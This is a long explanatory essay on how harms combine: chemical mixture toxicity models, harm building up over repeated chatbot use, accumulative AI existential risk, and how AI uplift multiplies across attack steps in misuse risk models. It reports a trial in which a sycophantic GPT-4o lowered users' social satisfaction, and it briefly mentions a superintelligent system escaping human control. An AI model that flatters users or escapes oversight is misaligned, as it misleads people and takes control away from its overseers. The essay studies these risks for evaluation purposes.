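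On a flatter curve, the order of the two predictions reverses. If E = x/(1 + x), a tenth of the half-effect dose of each chemical kills 9.1% on its own. Independent action then predicts that the ten chemicals together kill 61%, while concentration addition still predicts 50%. Rodea-Palomares, González-Pleiter and colleagues (2015) write in *Additivity and Interactions in Ecotoxicity of Pollutant Mixtures* that independent action always predicts less toxicity, but this holds only if the curves are steep enough. Cedergreen makes the safer claim that concentration addition is generally the slightly more cautious model.

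Concentration addition also avoids the scale problem that affects the data on smoking and asbestos. Its formula contains only doses, and the doses that produce a given effect are the same whether researchers record that effect as a difference, a ratio or a logarithm. The conclusion about interaction therefore doesn't depend on the scale. However, the method requires a measured dose and a full dose-response curve for every ingredient.

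### Something from nothing

Regulators commonly set limits for one chemical at a time, starting from the highest dose at which an experiment found no harmful effect. Several research groups have tested whether chemicals at such doses cause harm when combined.

Brian, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture*, exposed fathead minnows to five chemicals that act like the hormone estrogen, including bisphenol A and the synthetic estrogen ethinylestradiol. They measured vitellogenin, an egg yolk protein that male fish produce in quantity only when exposed to estrogenic chemicals. The chemicals' half-effect concentrations ranged from 0.9 nanograms per liter for ethinylestradiol to about 150 micrograms per liter for bisphenol A, a more than 160,000-fold difference. Concentration addition still predicted a half-effect concentration of 44.3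 micrograms per liter for the mixture, close to the observed 48.0.

Brian and colleagues then exposed the fish to each chemical at a fifth of its half-effect concentration. No chemical alone produced a response significantly different from that of untreated fish. All five together produced more than half the maximum response, in line with concentration addition, which predicts 50% because the five fractions add up to the equivalent of one half-effect concentration.

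A chemical can have an effect even when a test finds "no significant response". The statistical test covered 26 fish in seven groups, and a modest effect can easily go undetected in groups of about four fish. It can also go undetected in larger groups. If a chemical kills 5% of animals, a test on 20 animals has a 36% chance of finding no deaths. Ten such chemicals acting independently would together kill 40% of animals.

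Rodea-Palomares and colleagues describe two experiments on green algae in which every chemical was at a concentration with no significant effect of its own. One mixture contained 18 herbicides that act in the same way, and the other contained 11 chemicals that act in different ways. Each mixture was more toxic than any of its ingredients. Concentration addition accurately predicted the effect of the similar chemicals, and independent action accurately predicted the effect of the dissimilar ones. The result for the dissimilar chemicals surprised toxicologists, because independent action predicts no effect from a mixture whose ingredients have none. The prediction succeeded because the researchers used the small effects estimated from each chemical's concentration-response curve, whereas a regulator would have used zeros. Chemicals that act alike can cause harm together even when each truly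 has no effect alone, because ten doses that are each below the level at which a poison starts to do damage can add up to more than that level.

Setting a safe level for each substance therefore doesn't protect people from many substances at once, because it doesn't limit how many they are exposed to. In slides published by Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, toxicologist Andreas Kortenkamp recommends using a hazard index. This is the sum of each chemical's intake divided by its reference dose, the intake that regulators accept as safe. Ten chemicals at half their reference doses would each pass a separate check, but their hazard index is 5, above the limit of 1. Kortenkamp cautions that the index shows only that the combined exposure is above the acceptable level and does not estimate the size of the effect. Reference doses include a wide safety margin, so an index of 5 does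 not necessarily mean that anyone will fall ill.

### How often chemicals interact

Experiments are noisy, so measured effects rarely match a prediction exactly. Cedergreen therefore counts a mixture as synergistic only if it produces the effect at less than half the dose that concentration addition predicts. By this rule, 7% of 194 pesticide pairs were synergistic, and 3% of 21 metal pairs, or one pair at most.

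Among antifoulants, the chemicals in paints that keep marine life off ships' hulls, 26% of pairs were synergistic. Cedergreen's abstract lists 136 antifoulant pairs, but the results section shows that only 103 were pairs and the other 33 had three or four ingredients. Of those 33, 61% were synergistic. Cedergreen thinks the rates are high most likely because manufacturers select ingredients that strengthen one another.

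These frequencies could be too high or too low for chemicals that happen to occur together. Researchers tend to test mixtures they suspect of interacting, which raises the rate, but they often use hardy laboratory species, which may lower it. The twofold rule also means that some sizeable interactions are classed as additive. On the steeper of the two curves above, a mixture predicted to kill 20% of animals would kill 50% if it were twice as potent as predicted.

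*Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures* (Martin, Scholze and colleagues, 2021) compiled 1,220 experiments and reassessed 557 claims of a departure from additivity. Few of the departures were larger than the normal variation between studies. According to a European Food Safety Authority presentation of the review (EFSA, 2021), the review also ignored departures within a factor of two. It is therefore strong evidence that large interactions are rare, but weaker evidence about small ones.

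### Why another review found synergy in 77% of cases

Cedergreen, Pedersen and Fredensborg (2023), in *Quantifying synergistic interactions*, examined 1,064 combinations of a chemical with a parasite, such as a fungus or virus, in insects and other arthropods. In 77% of the combinations, more animals died than independent action predicted. That percentage is eleven times the rate among pesticide pairs, but the two figures count different things.

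| Combination | Reference model | What counts as synergy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide pairs | Concentration addition | More than twice as potent as predicted | 7% |
| Metal pairs | Concentration addition | More than twice as potent as predicted | 3% |
| Antifoulant pairs | Concentration addition | More than twice as potent as predicted | 26% |
| Three or four antifoulants | Concentration addition | More than twice as potent as predicted | 61% |
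| Chemical and parasite | Independent action | Any excess deaths | 77% |
| Chemical and parasite | Independent action | Excess deaths beyond a 5% margin | 66% |

The 77% includes every combination with more deaths than predicted, however small the difference. Even if nothing interacted, random error would put about half of the combinations above the prediction. Cedergreen and colleagues say that the share with statistically significant synergy would be considerably smaller.

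The result also depends on the choice of reference model. Suppose a chemical alone kills 30% of insects and a parasite alone kills 40%. Independent action predicts that both together will kill 58%, and simple addition of the two death rates predicts 70%. If 71% die, the excess is 13 percentage points under independent action and 1 point under simple addition. In the real data, there was an average excess of 13.1 points under independent action and an average shortfall of 1.4 points under simple addition.

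This change does not prove that there were no real interactions. Cedergreen and colleagues argue that independent action is the right model for deaths, because adding death rates can give more than 100%. Simple addition would be right in special cases, such as when every animal sensitive to the chemical could tolerate the parasite, and vice versa.

Few of the studies had measured full curves for the parasites, so the twofold rule could not be applied. A rough conversion suggests that many of the 77% would fail it. On the steeper curve, a rise in deaths from 58% to 71% corresponds to a mixture only 1.3 times as potent as predicted. The parasites' true curves may have a different shape, so this conversion is only illustrative.

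The selection of experiments also favored synergy. The hosts were pests in 86% of the combinations, and many of the researchers probably hoped to strengthen a natural parasite with a little insecticide. When a study reported deaths at several time points, the review used the one where deaths differed most from the prediction. Four publications supplied 41% of the combinations.

Part of the gap may still be biological. An animal needs energy both to fight an infection and to break down a poison, so Cedergreen and colleagues hypothesize that each task could weaken the other. The available data can't show how much of the difference between 7% and 77% this explains.

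### Which mixtures interact

Of the 73 synergistic pesticide mixtures that Cedergreen collected, 69 contained either an azole fungicide or a cholinesterase inhibitor, a type of insecticide that disrupts nerve signals. Azole fungicides block enzymes that animals use to break down other poisons, so an insecticide that the body would normally destroy stays active. The weedkiller atrazine instead stimulates enzymes that convert the insecticide chlorpyrifos into a more toxic form. In antifouling paints, zinc pyrithione and copper can react in the water to form copper pyrithione, which is more toxic than either.

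Chemicals in a mixture can interact to cause one kind of harm but not another. In *Synergistic Disruption of External Male Sex Organ Development by a Mixture* (2009), Christiansen, Scholze and colleagues gave pregnant rats four chemicals that block male hormones in different ways. The effects on the male offspring's nipples and prostate weight matched the additive predictions, but severe genital malformations appeared at doses two to three times lower than predicted. At the highest dose, the mixture caused these malformations in 94% of males. Given alone at the dose used in that mixture, only one of the four chemicals caused any, in about 5% of males. Christiansen and colleagues could not explain the difference with certainty. Measuring only nipples and organ weights would have missed the interaction.

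Interactions can also switch between synergy and antagonism depending on the size of the effect. Rodea-Palomares and colleagues found that the antibiotics tetracycline and erythromycin were synergistic in a cyanobacterium at doses that produced a 10% effect and antagonistic at doses that produced a 90% effect.

Some toxicologists expect interactions to weaken as the number of ingredients grows, an idea known as the funnel hypothesis. Most of the data that Rodea-Palomares and colleagues reviewed fit it, but some three-part mixtures were more synergistic than the pairs they contained. The antifoulants are another exception, since synergy was more common in the larger mixtures. Rodea-Palomares et al. suggest that a large mixture settles at a level of interaction that depends on the number and proportion of strongly interacting pairs in it. If so, adding ingredients would dilute a synergy when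 they are harmless or unrelated, but not when they strengthen the effects of the others.

Predicting which pairs of chemicals will interact is difficult, even with detailed biological data. In one contest, teams submitted 31 methods for ranking 91 pairs of drugs from synergistic to antagonistic, using gene activity in cells exposed to each drug alone. The organizers concluded that prediction is possible but not yet accurate.

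### Why regulators assume additivity, and who disagrees

*Guidance on harmonised methodologies* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out how EFSA assesses combined exposures. Its assessors assume concentration addition by default and use other models if the evidence supports them. They begin with simple, cautious estimates and collect more data only if these indicate a possible risk. According to *Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures in Foods* (González Combarros, González-García and colleagues, 2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN's food and health agencies have converged on the same default for chemicals that act similarly.

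Concentration addition is practical because it needs only data on single chemicals, so regulators don't have to test every possible mixture. It also fits most experiments to within a factor of two. Cedergreen argues that overlooking ordinary additive effects may be a larger error than overlooking a rare synergy, because people and wildlife are exposed to many pollutants at once. If one chemical makes another four times as toxic, the result is no worse than adding three more chemicals of similar strength.

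Herzler, Marx-Stoelting and colleagues at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment dispute how often regulators need to consider combined effects. In *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology* (2021), they accept that concentration addition usually predicts the size of a combined effect when there is one, but argue that regulators should not presume one without evidence of a shared or linked mechanism. They know of no study showing that accidental mixtures of chemicals, each below its legal limit, cause harm of wider relevance in humans. They concede that such harm would be hard to demonstrate and that a lack of studies does not prove safety.

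Herzler and colleagues also estimate that only 924 of 23,001 substances registered under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, both reach consumers and have a relevant hazard. The estimate leaves out exposure through the environment. The list is short for a regulator who considers one substance at a time, but 924 substances form more than 426,000 pairs.

Domingo and Nadal (2026), in *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, argue that rules for single substances systematically underestimate the risk from mixtures. But they also put true synergy at about 7% of pairs and say that most evidence at realistic doses supports additivity. The two sides therefore disagree more about exposure and the burden of proof than about synergy. Additive effects alone could exceed a safe total if people take in many chemicals that are each close to its limit. If most intakes are a thousandth of the limit, a hundred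 chemicals together would reach only a tenth of it.

One proposed remedy was a mixture assessment factor, which would tighten the limit for each chemical by a fixed ratio to account for exposure to the others. Herzler and colleagues object that a general factor would restrict many substances without evidence that they contribute to a harmful mixture. European Outdoor Group's *REACH revision not to be continued* lists the factor among the changes considered for a reform of REACH. On April 27, 2026, the European Commission announced that it would not propose the reform, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. Domingo and Nadal, in an article published less than two weeks earlier, had expected enforcement of such factors to begin in 2026.

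### What carries over to AI outputs

Evaluators who test whether two faults in an AI answer interact should choose a reference model before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever model gives the conclusion they want. In the parasite data, for example, the average excess is large under one model and absent under another.

The choice of additivity model makes no difference when one component does no harm on its own. If such a substance increases the toxic effect of another, Rodea-Palomares and colleagues call this potentiation. Suppose a chatbot's advice not to ask a pharmacist does no harm when the dose it gives is correct. Simple addition, independent action and concentration addition then all predict that a wrong dose is as harmful with this advice as without it, so any extra harm is an interaction under all three models.

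Joint tests of AI outputs have to be large. If a fault misleads one reader in a hundred, there is a 61% chance that nobody in a trial of 50 readers will be misled, so a developer could wrongly record the fault as harmless.

Evaluators can't test every combination, since even 20 kinds of fault form 190 pairs. The pesticide research suggests starting with pairs in which one part disables a defense against the other. Azole fungicides disable the enzymes that break down insecticides, much as the chatbot's reassurance removes the pharmacist's check. This is only an analogy, but it gives evaluators a reason to test a wrong dose combined with reassurance before a wrong dose combined with a rude tone.

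Concentration addition can't be applied to AI outputs, because they have no measured dose. A bias score of 0.1 is not a tenth of the amount of bias that would score 1, and nobody has established how much false reassurance does the same damage as a given prescription error. Without such equivalents, evaluators can combine only effects, and the size of any interaction will depend on the scale used and on how serious each fault was to begin with. They also can't apply the twofold rule, so a rate of interaction among AI harms would not be comparable with the 7% for pesticides.

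The low rate of synergy among pesticides is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse. Pollutants mostly mix by accident, but a person who misuses an AI system chooses what to combine. Antifouling paints are a closer parallel because manufacturers select the ingredients for their joint effect. Synergy is far more common in these paints. Even a low rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If 7% of pairs interacted strongly, a person who tested 30 unrelated pairs would have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

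## How harm builds up over repeated outputs

Evaluators can count AI outputs, although the outputs have no measured dose. They can quickly estimate the harm from a thousand mildly harmful answers by multiplying the harm of one answer by a thousand. This estimate is correct if the answers go to a thousand similar people who don't influence one another. If one person receives them all, it is correct only if the later answers do as much damage, on average, as the first.

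### Four shapes of response

The harm that repeated messages do to one person can grow in several ways. In a linear response, every message adds the same amount of harm. In a threshold response, messages do no harm until there are enough of them. A person who becomes sensitized suffers more from each new message than from the last, and a person whose response saturates suffers less. The table gives a simple formula for each response and compares three ways of sending 100 messages.

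| Response | Harm to one person from n messages | 100 messages to one person | 10 each to 10 people | 1 each to 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold | 0 up to 20 messages, then n − 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitizing | n² | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Saturating | √n | 10 | 32 | 100 |

Only the linear response gives the same total harm however the messages are spread, so in every other case an evaluator needs to know who received them. The shape of the response also determines which safeguards help. Suppose a sender plans to send 100 messages to one person, but the platform limits each person to ten, so the sender redirects the other 90 to nine new targets. The limit cuts total harm by nine-tenths if people become sensitized, but more than triples it if their responses saturate.

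A count of harmful outputs also leaves out the time a person has to recover between them. Suppose a daily message adds one unit of distress, and a tenth of the accumulated distress fades before the next message arrives. Distress levels off at 10 units, where the daily loss equals the daily gain. If the messages also weaken the person's ability to recover, so that only a twentieth fades each day, distress climbs toward 20.

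### Toxic messages, one at a time and in bulk

Research on toxic language has mostly scored individual texts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested language models on about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and scored the continuations with Google's Perspective API classifier. The classifier's score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, not how much harm the text does.

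Gehman and colleagues also scored sets of outputs. They generated 25 continuations of each opening, took the highest score for each and averaged these scores over the openings. They reported the share of openings for which at least one continuation reached 0.5. Because one continuation is enough, this share rises quickly with the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that reaches 0.5 in 2.7% of its continuations has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 25. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) later extended this kind of test to 17 languages.

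Neither measure detects a build-up of mild outputs. If 25 continuations each score 0.45, their maximum is 0.45 and none counts as toxic. A set with one continuation at 0.9 and 24 clean ones scores far worse on both measures, though a person who had to read all 25 might prefer that set.

The difference between the harm of one message and the harm of many matters most in a pile-on, where many people send hostile messages to the same target. One reply telling a student that her essay is embarrassing is rude. Five thousand such replies in a day could drive her offline, yet a moderator who judges each reply separately might find none that breaks the rules. Similarly, England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a course of conduct, which means at least two occasions if there is a single victim. A stranger who posts one reply and leaves doesn't meet that condition, unless the senders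 acted together. With a language model, one person could write all five thousand replies and keep each below a filter's threshold.

Surveys of online hostility usually report averages, which hide this kind of concentration. In *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) asked 15,202 people in 30 countries how often they had encountered hostility toward people like them in the past 30 days. The average was less than one incident a month in most of Western Europe and two or three in Turkey. An average of two could mean that everyone sees two insults or that one person in a hundred sees 200. Under the sensitizing formula above, the second case would do a hundred times as much harm.

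### Getting used to hate speech

People who often see hate speech may react to it less, and this loss of sensitivity can itself be harmful, as Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) found in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*. In their experiment with 76 people, those given desensitization training became less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its victims than a control group. They found the same pattern in two national surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, though surveys can't show whether exposure or prejudice came first. An evaluator who measured only how upset readers felt would record a saturating response, in which each exposure seems to do less harm, and would miss the growing prejudice, which mostly hurts people other than the readers.

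Desensitization may also extend to people outside the group under attack. Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, scanned the brains of 30 Polish adults. Half read hateful comments about Arab and Muslim migrants, and half read comments on other subjects, some of them also offensive. Everyone then read stories about people in pain. Among those who had read the hateful comments, a brain region involved in taking another person's perspective responded less to the pain, whether the sufferer was Arab or Polish. The difference appeared after about 14 minutes of reading, but each group had only 15 people, and weaker activity in one region doesn't show that anyone would treat others worse.

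*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest summary of this research, covering 55 studies published up to 2021. In eight experiments, exposure worsened attitudes toward the targeted groups by 0.41 standard deviations, though the confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.82. Exposure did not increase negative emotions about the content, which fits the idea that people can absorb prejudice without feeling shocked. The reported effect on depressive symptoms is very large, at 1.1 standard deviations, but it comes from only two experiments.

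These figures compare people who saw more hate speech with people who saw less. They don't show whether the tenth message does more damage than the first, so they can't distinguish between the four shapes.

Hateful messages can also multiply. Madriaza and colleagues found, again from only two studies, that hateful comments prompt more hate in later comments. If each hateful comment, including the provoked ones, led to half a further comment on average, 100 original comments would result in 200 in all. Total harm would still be proportional to the number of original comments, but an evaluator who scored only the originals would miss half the harm. If each comment provoked one or more others, the chain would not die out.

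### Sensitization among targets

There is some evidence that people targeted by hostility become more sensitive to it. In *Anticipated discrimination in daily life*, a ten-day diary study, people with more past exposure to discrimination expected more of it. People who expected it more often than others did found incidents more stressful and had stronger physical symptoms afterward. The diaries can't show that earlier incidents caused the stronger reactions, since people who react strongly may also remember and expect more discrimination.

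*Real-time racial discrimination, affective states, salivary cortisol and alpha-amylase in Black adults* compared each person with themselves on different days, which removes stable differences in temperament. Cortisol, a stress hormone, normally falls over the course of a day. It fell less steeply on days when people reported more microaggressions (small slights, often unintended) than usual. This is evidence that mild incidents have a physical effect, but the analysis assumes that each additional incident has the same effect.

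American students interviewed for *Is microaggression an oxymoron?* also disagreed about the effect of repeated slights. More of them thought that slights wear people down than thought that people get used to them.

Both groups may be right about different people. Madriaza and colleagues cite research in which bystanders who often see hate speech become desensitized and intervene less. The target of a pile-on could become more sensitive to each message while bystanders become less likely to defend her.

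### Weeks and months with a chatbot

Longitudinal studies of chatbots follow the same people over many conversations. The effects found so far are mostly small and depend heavily on what researchers assigned at random.

In one of the first large trials, OpenAI and MIT researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages, about eleven a day each. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives the scales, which run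 from 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence and problematic use.

The revised results show no significant effect of voice or conversation type on any of the four outcomes, though the first version, from March 2025, had reported some. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes. This could mean that harm grows with use, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

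*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a dose–response experiment. The researchers altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with briefly every weekday for four weeks. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest, so a higher dose did not always have a larger effect.

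Over time, enjoyment fell and attachment grew. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Sadness at ending the conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Much of this rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it would be wrong to assume that sadness would keep rising by 2 points a week for a year.

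Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of individual participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. Yet warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

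A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and its topic had no detectable effect a month later. This doesn't prove that there is a threshold, because if 20 conversations contributed equally to a difference of 0.06, each would contribute 0.003, which is too small to detect in a trial of this size. Toxicologists faced the same problem with chemicals that had no significant effect alone.

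Flattery has a clearer effect. The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. Some used no AI, and the rest had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People who used the agreeable version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

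The agreeable version also narrowed the gap between people's wish to seek advice from the AI and their wish to seek it from friends and family. This effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so it looks more like a jump followed by a plateau than a steady build-up. But people's feeling that the AI understood them kept growing. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

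They also argue that small effects could become important across hundreds of millions of users. The harm adds up across people, even if the effect on each person doesn't grow. An average drop of 0.19 points doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Everyone could have lost 0.19, or one person in ten could have lost 1.9, which would probably be worse. On the trial's main outcomes, the effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI.

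The longest follow-up is an observational study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and they used it more for companionship. Sustained use was associated with less time with other people in person and lower well-being. The link was weak, with one standard deviation more use at the start predicting 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being through continued use.

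Zhang and colleagues think chatbots displace human company. However, they measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to a chatbot because they were already isolated. Almost two-thirds of the original sample had also dropped out. The three-week flattery trial found no drop in time spent with others, but displacement might take longer than three weeks.

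None of these studies randomly assigned people to several different amounts of use, which is necessary to find the shape of the response. If researchers assigned groups to 5, 20 or 80 similar conversations, losses in well-being of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.32 standard deviations would indicate a linear response, while losses of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 would indicate saturation. Such a trial is difficult because the effects are small. It would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, compared with about 400 for a difference of 0.20.

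### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of accumulation to whole societies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline humanity could not recover from. In the usual, decisive version, one sudden event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control, causes the disaster. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040, when fake media have ruined public debate, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch everyone and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of earlier jobs.

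This is a threshold response combined with sensitization, because each disruption leaves society less able to absorb the next. But societies also repair themselves. In the earlier example of daily distress, damage leveled off at 10 units because a tenth of it faded each day. A society that collapses at 12 units would survive at that rate of repair, but not if only a twentieth faded each day. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that society generally becomes more fragile, and leaves the level of the threshold to other work. The argument therefore shows how a catastrophe could happen, but not how likely it is.

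The philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. His view is partly compatible with Kasirzadeh's, since the final shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario could count as that event. But the two views imply different precautions. If a modest shock can destroy a weakened society, preventing a few extreme events is not enough, and governments also have to stop the erosion.

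Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety assessments underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. This is a more modest case than one that depends on a final collapse. Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, but together the conversations make it harder for the user to consider other explanations.

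They give three reasons why such harm is easy to miss. No single striking moment draws attention to it. Its cause is hard to establish, since a person may use an assistant because they are already isolated. It is also harder to measure than a bad answer, which an evaluator can copy and inspect. They conclude that developers can't infer from acceptable sample outputs that a system is safe for sustained use. That conclusion is sound, because the first message can be harmless under any of the four shapes.

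Their broader claim, that assessors commonly neglect such harms, has less support because they did not survey actual assessments. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* is one example of an assessment that omits these harms. It uses a language model to rate reported incidents one at a time on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. According to its documentation, it does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Adding up its ratings would not capture them either, because many mild harms never become reported incidents. The tracker's makers disclose this limit, so it would be the reader's mistake to treat a low count of severe incidents as proof that little harm had occurred.

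Benefits can also accumulate. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a companion chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so part of the improvement probably came from taking part in the study. Li and colleagues accept that repeated use is not harmful in itself and ask evaluators to name a specific bad outcome before looking for it.

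The main objection that Li and colleagues consider is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They answer that the amount of testing should depend on the product, so a tool for one isolated task would need far less than a permanent personal adviser. This is reasonable for effects the size of those in the flattery trial. For effects ten times smaller, even a large developer would struggle to run a trial for every new model and would have to rely on monitoring after release.

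Monitoring has its own drawback, because finding a pattern across months of conversations requires storing them. Li and colleagues recommend consent, short retention and narrow access. Without such limits, a company that stored intimate conversations to look for signs of dependence would put its users at risk of a serious privacy breach.

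## How the steps of an attack combine into a chance of success

An attack with several steps may do no harm unless every step works, whereas a hostile message does some harm on its own. An attacker could therefore get a lot of help from an AI model and cause no damage, or get a little help with the one step they had never managed and cause a great deal.

The standard model of misuse is the one that Anterola and colleagues use for phishing:

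expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) further splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. An AI system can raise any of these factors, and the increases multiply. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, succeed in 10% of them and do USD 1 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is USD 10 million a year. Doubling any one of the three quantities adds USD 10 million. Doubling all three brings the total to USD 80 million, an increase of 70 million, while the three separate increases add up to 30 million. The other 40 million comes from the increases in combination, so a claim that "half the increase came from more attempts" depends on a convention for dividing that amount among the factors.

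### Required steps and alternative routes

Take an attack with two required steps, each with a 0.1 chance of success. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 get through the first step and 10 of those get through the second, so the attack succeeds 1% of the time. For any number of required steps,

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance of passing that step among attempts that have passed all the earlier ones. The formula holds even if the steps aren't independent, because each p counts only the attempts that reached that step. The result is correct only if the values of p are, and testing the second step in isolation may give the wrong value.

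Some steps have alternatives. An attacker might get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and needs only one of these to work. Engineers call this structure an OR-gate. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works follows the formula for independent action in toxicology:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The table shows what happens under each structure when an AI system raises a chance of 0.1 to 0.5.

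| | Two required steps | Two alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Help with one | 0.05 (adds 0.04) | 0.55 (adds 0.36) |
| Help with both | 0.25 (adds 0.24) | 0.75 (adds 0.56) |
| Sum of the two separate gains | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Uplift is superadditive when both steps are required, because help with the first lets five times as many attempts reach the second. It is subadditive when the routes are alternatives, because some of the help with one route goes to attempts that would have succeeded by the other. In both cases, the interaction (the gap between the combined uplift and the sum of the separate uplifts) is the product of the two increases, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Other numbers would change the size of the interaction but not its direction, as long as the help raises both chances.

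These results are for differences in probability. On the ratio scale, required steps don't interact, because help with either step alone multiplies the chance of success by 5 and help with both multiplies it by 25. Differences matter more here than ratios, as they do for asbestos and smoking.

The formula for alternative routes assumes the routes are independent, but real routes often share a weakness. If a single security measure would stop both routes, the second adds little to the chance of success. Sienicki and Sienicki write that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but overall risk also depends on alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

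Retrying a step works like adding an alternative route. A step with a 10% chance of success has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. But if the attacker lacks a necessary skill, every try fails for the same reason, so retrying doesn't help.

### Bottlenecks

An attack that requires several steps can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. Suppose three required steps have chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. The attack then succeeds about 4% of the time. An AI system that made the first two steps certain would raise this only to 5%, while one that raised the last step's chance to 0.5 would raise it to 40.5%. Because the last step is the bottleneck, a model could do very well in tests of the other two without making the attack much more likely to succeed.

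The first system's abilities matter more once someone overcomes the bottleneck by other means. Making the first two steps certain adds about 1 percentage point to the attack's chance of success if the last step has a 0.05 chance of succeeding, and 9.5 points if it has a 0.5 chance. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to model whole attacks, because a capability that is below the level of concern alone may reach it in combination with another.

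Halving the chance of success at a 0.9 step halves the attacker's overall chance, just as halving it at the 0.05 step does, so defenders need not always concentrate on the bottleneck. They should look for the step that takes the fewest resources to make harder and has no easy alternative.

Bottlenecks can also be defined by cost. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues that counts any step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Costs add across steps, so the savings from AI add too, but the resulting increases in the number of attacks a criminal can afford do not. If an attack has two steps that cost USD 5 each, a budget of USD 100 pays for 10 attempts. Halving the cost of one step raises this to about 13, and halving both raises it to 20. The joint gain is therefore 10 attempts, while the two separate gains of about 3.3 sum to only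 about 6.7. Murray and colleagues prefer to identify bottlenecks by likelihood, which they think may apply to more kinds of risk.

### Putting numbers on uplift

Murray and colleagues' method has six steps. Researchers choose a set of representative scenarios, break each into measurable factors, and estimate the harm without AI. They then pick indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each factor would change at a given score, and combine the answers by simulation. The result is a range of probable damage.

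*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It distinguishes three types of uplift. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is more attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better defended victims.

Target uplift can raise expected harm even as the success rate falls. If criminals attack small firms with a 20% chance of success and a gain of USD 100,000, the expected damage per attempt is USD 20,000. If AI lets them attack large firms with a 2% chance of success and a gain of USD 5 million, the expected damage rises to USD 100,000. An evaluator who tracked only the success rate would think the criminals had become less dangerous.

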